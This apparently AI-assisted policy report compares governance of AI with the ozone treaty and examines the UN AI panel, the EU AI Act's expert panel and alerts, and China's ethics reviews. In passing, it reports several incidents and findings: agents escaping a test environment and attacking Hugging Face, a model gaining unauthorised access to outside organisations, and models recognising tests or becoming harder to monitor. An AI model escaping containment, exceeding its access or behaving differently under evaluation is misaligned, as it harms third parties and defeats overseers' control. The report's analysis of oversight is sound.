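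The panel's main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. The panel says that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. It also describes large benefits, such as earlier detection of breast cancer and faster materials research, and finds that they depend heavily on local skills and institutions.

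The panel therefore sees the same evidence dilemma that Singer and colleagues described in California, and it gives several reasons why evidence may arrive too late for policymakers to use. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose which results officials see. Models may have memorised the answers to a test, or score so highly that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Some can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Agents that work for long periods without supervision are even harder to assess.

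The panel proposes more realistic tests, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release. It thinks the dilemma is serious but not insurmountable. That may be right, but a yearly report is slow for this purpose. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow three- to eightfold between reports.

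Briefs are meant to fill the gap. The panel announced its first on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow AI development. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The brief didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this incident didn't guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. The panel moved quickly, but briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

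Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Like the UN panel, it can't bind anyone. The report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also covers benefits, inequality and human rights. The UN panel cites the report for several claims about testing, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be.

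### Conflicts of interest

Candidates for the UN panel had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests to the UN. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published soon after the preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the public couldn't see these declarations. The panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs were at large American technology companies. These critics weren't hostile to the idea of a panel, and Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

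On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) made the allegations more specific. It reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Until then, the UN had said publicly that disclosure helps keep the panel's advice impartial.

Ties to a donor don't show that anyone changed a finding, and four days earlier the panel had published a brief that was unflattering to OpenAI. But money can influence which risks a panel studies as well as what it concludes about them. Tucker and colleagues had already asked why catastrophic risk received more attention than the harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research of some prominent members. They recommended published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest,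 and rules on when a member must step aside. The panel should adopt these ordinary precautions.

The ozone treaty's technical panel has always included engineers from the industries it studies, because they know whether a replacement chemical will work. The treaty's secretariat publishes their declarations of interest, and governments set the limits themselves. A panel can apparently function despite close ties to industry if outsiders can see those ties.

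### How ozone findings became law

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but limited no chemical. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider this kind of agreement as a model for AI. They call it a framework convention, in which states first accept general obligations and then specify them in later agreements called protocols.

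Two months after the signing, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by mid-1998. Scientists hadn't yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, so governments faced an evidence dilemma of their own. They agreed on a moderate limit and a procedure for tightening it.

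Under the Protocol, governments must review the limits at least every four years. They convene expert panels at least a year before each review. The three current panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and technology and economics. Any government can then propose an "adjustment", a change in how much of an already controlled chemical countries may produce or consume, and by when. The secretariat must circulate the proposal six months before the annual meeting of governments.

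The treaty's members first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after official notice of it, for every member, including any that voted against it. No government has to ratify it, and one that can't accept it has to leave the treaty. Governments have always agreed by consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably makes holding out less attractive.

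The 1992 adjustment to the ozone treaty shows how quickly panels' findings can lead to binding limits. Governments had already tightened the original limits in London in 1990. In late 1991 the scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over the middle latitudes in spring and summer, when more people are outdoors. The technical panel also found then that industrialised countries could give up nearly all CFCs within several years. On 25 November 1992, in Copenhagen, governments agreed to cut CFCs by 75% from 1 January 1994 and phase them out completely from 1 January 1996. The change became binding on 22 September 1993.

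| Year | Allowed under the 1987 treaty | After the 1990 adjustment | After the 1992 adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of an industrialised country's 1986 consumption of the main CFCs. A country that used 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could have used 80,000 in 1996 under the original treaty and 50,000 under the London schedule. After Copenhagen it could use none, apart from small exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

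Adjustments have two limits. They apply only to chemicals the treaty already covers; adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Adjustments also bind only states, so each government still needs a domestic law to make its companies comply. The US Congress had prepared for this in 1990 by telling the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the national phase-out whenever the treaty's schedule did. Without that instruction, every adjustment might have needed a new vote in Congress.

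Neither the United States nor China can veto an adjustment under the ozone treaty, but either could block a lasting change under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues.

### Trade, money and compliance

A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have kept making CFCs and taken customers from the countries that stopped. To prevent this, the treaty barred members from importing CFCs from most non-members starting in 1990, and from exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. Members also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. The threat of losing both suppliers and markets grew as more countries joined the treaty, and eventually every country did.

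Developing countries had used few CFCs and didn't want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. The treaty gave them an extra ten years to meet its limits, and in 1990 governments created a fund, paid for by industrialised countries, to cover the additional cost of switching away from CFCs. Developing and industrialised countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

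Members report their production, imports and exports of the chemicals every year. If a country falls behind, a committee of ten governments examines the case and recommends help, a warning or a suspension of treaty privileges. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories, which shut by the end of 2000. The aid and the restrictions together probably worked better than either would have alone.

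Atmospheric monitoring can reveal violations of the ozone treaty that governments don't report. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years although countries were reporting almost no production. Another team traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China, but the monitoring network had too few stations to identify every source. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

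### The climate panel's approved summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) involves governments much more closely in the writing. Scientists draft the reports, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it in later negotiations. But the approval process causes delay, and officials may weaken the wording. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that an assessment cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

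Developing countries wanted a limited link between governments and the AI panel, but richer countries opposed anything that might become a channel for political influence. The United Nations states that the panel's findings aren't subject to UN review or approval. The resolution also let the panel's members write their own procedures. The panel can publish faster and more bluntly than the IPCC, but a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it.

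Line-by-line government approval has not given climate science the force of law. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target for cutting emissions, and the other members cannot vote to tighten it. The ozone scientists publish their assessments without line-by-line approval, and governments then decide separately what to do about the limits. For AI, requiring governments to discuss limits after the panel reports, and giving them the power to make their decision binding, would be worth more than having them approve the panel's wording.

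### What the ozone treaty had that AI lacks

The Montreal Protocol had a quantity that governments could measure and that remained a good guide to ozone damage. It weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys relative to CFC-11, so 100 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a weight of 0.8, count as 80. A tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage whoever makes it, and roughly the same next year as this year. A FLOP of training compute has no such stable effect. An adjustment procedure could lower a compute threshold as methods improved, but the AI panel can't yet tell governments how much risk a given reduction would remove, whereas the ozone scientists could calculate how much chlorine would remain in the atmosphere under each schedule.

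AI is closer to the ozone case in its number of producers. In 1987 fewer than two dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that single suppliers hold 80% or more of the market at several steps in making AI chips: ASML in the most advanced printing machines, TSMC in manufacturing and Nvidia in design. A treaty could in principle deny chips to countries that don't join, much as the Montreal Protocol denied them CFCs.

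But that would need American support. Tucker and colleagues report that an export-control order in June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The United States can evidently stop a frontier model, at least for a while, but it voted against the panel.

Substitutes are the hardest part of the comparison. For many uses of CFCs, replacements weren't ready in 1987. The treaty's limits created a market for them, and DuPont, which stood to sell them, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Customers wanted cold food and insulating foam and didn't care which gas provided them. With a frontier model, the capability that customers pay for is often the one that creates the danger, since a model that is good at finding security flaws can help repair or exploit them. Narrower systems could replace general ones in some uses, but companies would give up more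 than DuPont did.

Some limits on AI, such as a ban on letting it launch nuclear weapons, would cost AI companies almost nothing. These limits are a more promising place to start than a general limit on capability, though they would prevent less.

National interest also made agreement on ozone easier. In the 1980s American officials estimated that the benefits of cutting CFCs, mainly fewer skin cancers, far exceeded the costs. Many American officials now believe the opposite about restraining AI because they see AI as the main field of economic and strategic competition, and a voting rule can do little to change that.

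### Attempts to supply a treaty

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) set the end of 2026 as the deadline. The signatories wanted the red lines to be "clear and verifiable", according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). They let governments decide what the lines should be, which made the call easier to sign but postponed most of the disagreement. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached an agreement.

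On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Shared alerts could still give the UN panel and national regulators better evidence. But each signatory decides when testing is appropriate, so it would be hard to show that one had broken its promise on testing.

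Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't make them do it, but he at least has a timetable he can use. Under the resolution that created the panel, the chairs of the 2027 Global Dialogue are to seek "common understandings on priority areas" among governments, which will feed into the review that begins that autumn.

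A year is very little time to negotiate even a framework without limits. Negotiators worked on the Vienna Convention for about three years, and the Montreal Protocol took another two and a half. If governments did sign an AI framework in late 2027 and then moved at the same pace, the first binding limits would come in 2030. They could save time by including an adjustment procedure and a first limit, even a weak one, in the original agreement.

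*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an essay in a law journal, questions whether international institutions could or should regulate something as ubiquitous as AI. This is a good argument against a treaty on AI in general, but a weaker one against a treaty limited to the training of frontier models. The Montreal Protocol was similarly narrow, regulating a short list of chemicals that a few companies made rather than refrigeration as a whole.

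### International law without a new treaty

States don't have to wait for a treaty before using international law. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton say that recent warnings from AI executives require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

Existing law offers a starting point. One article in the online law journal Just Security argues that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology, as the International Court of Justice found when it applied the rules on the use of force to every kind of weapon. Another explains that international law bars states from using AI agents to coerce other states or undermine their sovereignty. It adds that states arguably have a duty to take care when they allow people to develop and deploy agents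 on their territory.

That duty of care is the most useful part here because it would cover private companies through the governments that host them. Suppose an American company's agents shut down hospitals abroad. The injured state could claim that the United States had known of the danger and failed to take reasonable precautions. The UN panel's reports might then matter in a way its mandate doesn't mention, because a government that had received them would find it harder to say nobody could have foreseen the harm.

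The injured state would have trouble finding a court. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. The General Assembly could instead ask the court for an advisory opinion on what care states owe each other over AI, and the United States couldn't veto the request. The Assembly did this for climate change, and in July 2025 the court answered that states have legal duties to prevent significant harm to the climate. An opinion on AI wouldn't be binding, and the judges would be unlikely to choose a compute threshold or a testing schedule, but the opinion could give national courts and legislatures a standard of care to apply to domestic companies.

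## The European Union's scientific panel and its power to issue alerts

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into products. It puts extra duties on the providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable or widespread enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office and can fine companies that break them. An expert panel advises the office and can send it a qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. The office must then decide within two weeks whether to act, a stronger duty than any government has to the UN panel, but it can choose not to.

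### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have at least one member if a suitable candidate applies, and none may have more than three. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The Commission's list includes eleven members from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. Among them is Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the UN panel.

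Members can't work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and update the declaration when something changes. The panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. Critics of the UN panel had asked for the same thing there.

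The Commission still has a good deal of control over the panel. It selects the members, appoints the chair after the panel recommends one, and decides who works on each task. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members can start preparing an alert whenever they like, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for work on other alerts.

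Sending an alert requires a simple majority of all 60 members, or 31 votes. An earlier draft required a qualified majority, which Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) criticized as too strict for a warning that triggers nothing automatically. The final text dropped that requirement. An absent member would normally count against an alert, but the panel's rules may provide for a silence procedure, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing.

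### The 10²⁵ threshold

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

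Suppose a company called Alder trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10% below the threshold. With twice as many parameters, the model would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed the threshold. The Act counts cumulative compute, including later training meant to improve the model before release. If Alder used another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that, the smaller model would reach 1.1 × 10²⁵ and also exceed the threshold.

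A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can reject the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission must consider criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the number of users and results on capability tests. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. The compute threshold is therefore partly a way to select models for closer inspection.

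### How a compute threshold ages

The draft treaty on halting AI cites a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in December 2023, when negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act, would take about 4 × 10²³ by December 2026. When DeepSeek-R1 appeared in early 2025, its training compute was less than half the EU threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on an AI forum, quotes him as writing that many used "considerably less" and reports that the figure includes training after the initial stage.

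This doesn't show that any Claude model is below the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. The statement is a bigger problem for Illinois, where the audit law covers only models above 10²⁶. But someone replying to the forum post pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more, and in Illinois one such model is enough to make a company of Anthropic's size subject to the audit requirement.

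The forum post concludes more broadly that monitoring large computing clusters may already be close to failing as a way to slow the spread of AI, because smaller clusters are enough. That seems right for any scheme that covers only clusters big enough for 10²⁶ FLOP. It is less of a problem for the draft treaty, which prohibits training runs a hundred times smaller.

Kaplan also says that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If outside specialists can't estimate the figure reliably, a regulator has to rely on the company's own figure or inspect its records.

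The EU can revise its threshold more easily than Illinois can. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. But a lower threshold would also cover more models that pose little risk, and it would become outdated in the same way.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies use pretraining loss, among other measures, to set common limits. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so it reflects better methods as well as more compute. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on this loss. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a company could make a model much more capable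 without changing its pretraining loss.

### An invented alert from start to finish

Suppose Alder sells its 9 × 10²⁴ model in the EU. A panel member who specialises in cybersecurity tests the public version and finds that it can break into hospital networks with very little help.

1. She gathers evidence. If she wants to see Alder's internal records, she must first be the rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, and the Commission may decline to appoint one. She also needs the backing of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to consider her request. It may refuse, with reasons, if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Even after obtaining the records, it may withhold them if it sees a security risk.

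2. The panel votes. The European Commission's *Article 90* page, which reproduces the law, gives two grounds for an alert. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. Alder's model might qualify on both. With 31 votes, the panel sends an alert containing the facts, its reasons and a contact at the company. The Commission can't block this step.

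3. The AI Office decides what to do. It has two weeks from receiving a complete alert, but if it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. The office may then close the alert without further action. The regulation requires it to give reasons for refusing an information request, but not for closing an alert.

4. The Commission may designate the model as posing systemic risk, which would put the extra duties on Alder. It may also decline. If it does designate the model, Alder can ask it to reconsider after six months.

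5. The Commission may demand documents and information from Alder. It may also choose to talk to the company first, or not to ask.

6. The AI Office may evaluate the model, if the documents are insufficient to judge whether Alder is complying or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and may appoint outside experts, including panel members. It doesn't have to test anything.

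7. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission may ask Alder to reduce the risk. It may also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can decline to do either, or accept a promise from Alder, make it binding and close the case.

8. The Commission may fine Alder for breaking the Act, misleading officials, refusing access or ignoring a request to restrict the model. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Alder's turnover is €400 million, 3% is €12 million, so the maximum is €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, it is €600 million. The Commission must hear the company before imposing a fine, and may decide not to impose one.

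9. Alder can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Going to court doesn't suspend the decision unless a judge orders it.

The regulation gives the panel no appeal if the AI Office closes its alert. The public may not find out, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but doesn't mention publishing alerts. The Future of Life Institute had asked for alerts to be published without the company's name, along with a summary of the AI Office's decision. Publication is the main source of the American reactor safety committee's influence, and the panel can't rely on it if its alerts go unpublished.

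The fines, which are the main sanction, are much larger than those in Illinois and could influence even a very large company. The Act calls a recall a request, and an executive who ignored one would not face prison, unlike a British scientist who kept an embryo past the legal limit.

### Whether the Act covers research

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts models that developers create and use solely for scientific research. A company can start a training run of any size without permission. The Commission's strongest measures control whether a model is available in the EU, so Alder could withdraw its model from Europe and still train a more capable one.

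Some duties nevertheless apply before release. A provider may have to notify the Commission while a model is still in training. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from "the development" of those models as well as from their sale and use. It also requires them to protect the models against theft and to report serious incidents.

Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice, which calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including evaluations at set points during development. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company that signs must also decide who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must give those people enough staff, money, information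 and computing power. These duties affect how a company runs its research but do not limit what it may build.

One way to reconcile the exemption with the duties is to read the duties as applying to a company that releases a model, and then covering that model's development too. Unreleased models are the difficult case. According to the Act's preamble, a model is not on the market if its developer uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to design its next one could argue that this is internal work. The Commission could reply that the research is essential to the products the company sells. The outcome will determine whether the Act covers much of the automated AI research that Amodei wants to slow down.

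The summer's incidents have already raised a version of this question, because one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and then attacked Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers such escaped models, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. An agent that attacks a real company is operating in the real world, but the Act's rules on real-world testing were written for planned trials. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model, or a closely related one, were already on sale. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, thinks the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

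### The special meeting of 9 October

The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October 2026. It discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement.

The Commission had already started its own inquiries. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that it was talking to both companies. In August the Commission used those powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On the day of the special meeting, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic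 about the cyberattacks.

The requests to those two companies concerned the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews's reporting.

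After the special meeting, the panel contributed questions to the requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The October meeting covered that subject, so the panel may have influenced this question too.

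By early December, the Commission had announced no further enforcement, such as an evaluation, a restriction or a fine. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

The Commission had also not announced a qualified alert, and it did not mention one in its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November. An alert about these incidents would probably have added little, because its main purpose is to start an inquiry and one was already under way. The panel was also new. Its November meeting was its first in person, and members were still deciding what to work on. So far it has influenced enforcement by giving advice that the Commission wanted. Its power to issue alerts will matter more when the panel is worried about a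 model and the Commission isn't.

### Independence and resources

Several members have links to the industry. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links are hard to avoid because until recently few people outside the companies could study frontier models closely. The rule against contracts with providers covers only contracts that could affect a member's independence, which leaves room for judgment. Published declarations let outsiders look for conflicts of interest but don't remove them.

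The panel's dependence on the Commission seems a bigger problem. The Commission promotes European AI as well as regulating it, much as the American Atomic Energy Commission once did with nuclear power. The European Commission also faces American opposition to international AI rules. If it wanted to avoid a dispute with a large American company, it could close an alert quietly. The panel's members have signed confidentiality agreements, which might discourage them from complaining in public.

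The AI Office also has limited resources. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began. By October, the Commission was facing criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The panel adds expertise, but its 60 members have other jobs and can't replace a permanent testing staff.

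CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued in June that the AI Office must be able to test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports. It noted that the EU's cybersecurity agency had spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access under the Act, so it now lacks staff and equipment more than legal authority. It has also set up confidential channels for employees and users to report violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). These channels may uncover problems that a company's own documents leave out.

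Uuk reports that in November three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders for full enforcement. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to check what companies declare about their compute and test results. Checking compute would be a sensible place to start, because companies calculate their own figures for the 10²⁵ threshold.

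More staff would not help much with models that anyone can download. The Act exempts some open-source models from part of its rules, but not those with systemic risk. A foreign developer that offers a model in the EU must appoint a representative there, and the Commission could order that representative to withdraw the model, but the copies people had downloaded would keep working. CEPS says the attempt to enforce the rules against DeepSeek showed how little they achieve once people are copying the files.

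## China's compulsory ethics review of AI research

China requires some AI projects at universities and private companies to pass an ethics review before work starts, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts most research until a model reaches the market. Projects on a short government list also need a second review by outside experts, who can in effect block them. However, each institution appoints and pays for the committee that does the first review, and the government has published very little about what the reviewers decide.

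### From gene-edited babies to AI

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Investigators found that he had used a forged ethics approval. Health ministry rules had forbidden editing embryos for reproduction since 2003, but no criminal law dealt with it directly, so in December 2019 a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, then about $430,000.

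The government responded with criminal penalties and stricter oversight of research. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The law firm Han Kun (2023) lists the main steps on oversight, starting with a 2019 plan for a national science ethics committee. It considers the early rules too general to apply in practice, and says advances in AI and gene editing drew officials' attention beyond medicine. In February 2023, the National Health Commission's *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research* (2023) set detailed rules for medical research on people. That autumn, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies extended ethics review to research in general.

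AI research therefore came under a system that officials had developed mainly for medicine. The system resembles the AI review boards that Roman Yampolskiy proposed, and it applies regardless of who funds the research.

### Who needs a committee, and for which projects

The Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) took effect on 1 December 2023. Institutions working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must have an ethics committee if their research involves "sensitive" areas, a term the measures don't define. The committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in the field, people trained in ethics or law, and people from other institutions. The institution provides the money and staff and must ensure the committee can work independently. An institution without an adequate committee must commission another institution's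 committee to do the review.

Projects need approval if they use human participants or personal data, use laboratory animals, or may create ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Read literally, this rule covers the training of most large language models, because their training text contains personal information. But the decision to apply starts with the project's own staff, who assess its risks using a method that their institution's committee has written.

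The second review applies to seven activities. Four are in biology and medicine, including basic research that alters the genes of human embryos. The other three concern AI:

- developing systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- developing models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness
- developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

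No item on the list depends on a number such as training compute, so reviewers have to judge what counts as highly autonomous. The list also doesn't mention three of the four risks that Amodei wants outsiders to test for (cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research), and it covers the fourth, loss of control, only where a system makes decisions in a dangerous setting.

### The AI measures of 2026

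In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and ten other bodies published a draft that dealt only with AI, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). Ten departments adopted a final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. MIIT announced it on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The measures are in force, though still officially a trial.

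The AI measures take most of their procedure from the 2023 rules. Under them, committees are to consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. The two ministries don't need the legislature's approval to change the list of activities that require a second review, so the list is much easier to revise than the British limit on embryo research. So far they have kept the three AI activities listed in 2023.

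The draft required applicants to assess the risks of "misuse, and abuse" as well as those of the intended use. The unofficial translation of the final text in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* mentions only risks from the technology's expected application. If that translation is accurate, applicants no longer have to consider, for example, whether a criminal could use the model to attack a hospital, although the committee could still ask about it.

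The measures also provide for service centres, which can review projects for institutions that have no suitable committee. The final version also lets a centre carry out the second review, but the same centre cannot do both reviews of a project.

### A listed project from application to follow-up

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou wants to develop software that runs a chemical plant and can open or close valves without an operator's approval. The software would be highly autonomous and used in a dangerous setting, so the project is on the list.

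The project's leader applies to the company's ethics committee before work starts. The application describes the algorithms, the sources of data and money, the planned tests and the expected users. It also includes a risk assessment with an emergency plan, and a written promise to follow the ethics rules.

At least five committee members must attend the meeting. They might ask whether an operator could override the software, since controllability is one of the six subjects. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes and review it again, according to MIIT's official explanation of the measures (2026). A decision needs two-thirds of the members present, or four votes if five attend. If the committee refuses, the leader has three working days to appeal, but only to the same committee.

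If the committee is satisfied, the company applies to the provincial authorities for the second review. A state-owned company under the central government applies to a ministry instead. Government officials then appoint at least five experts in the technology, ethics and law, or have a service centre organise the review. Nobody from the company's committee can serve, and the experts must declare any direct interest in the project.

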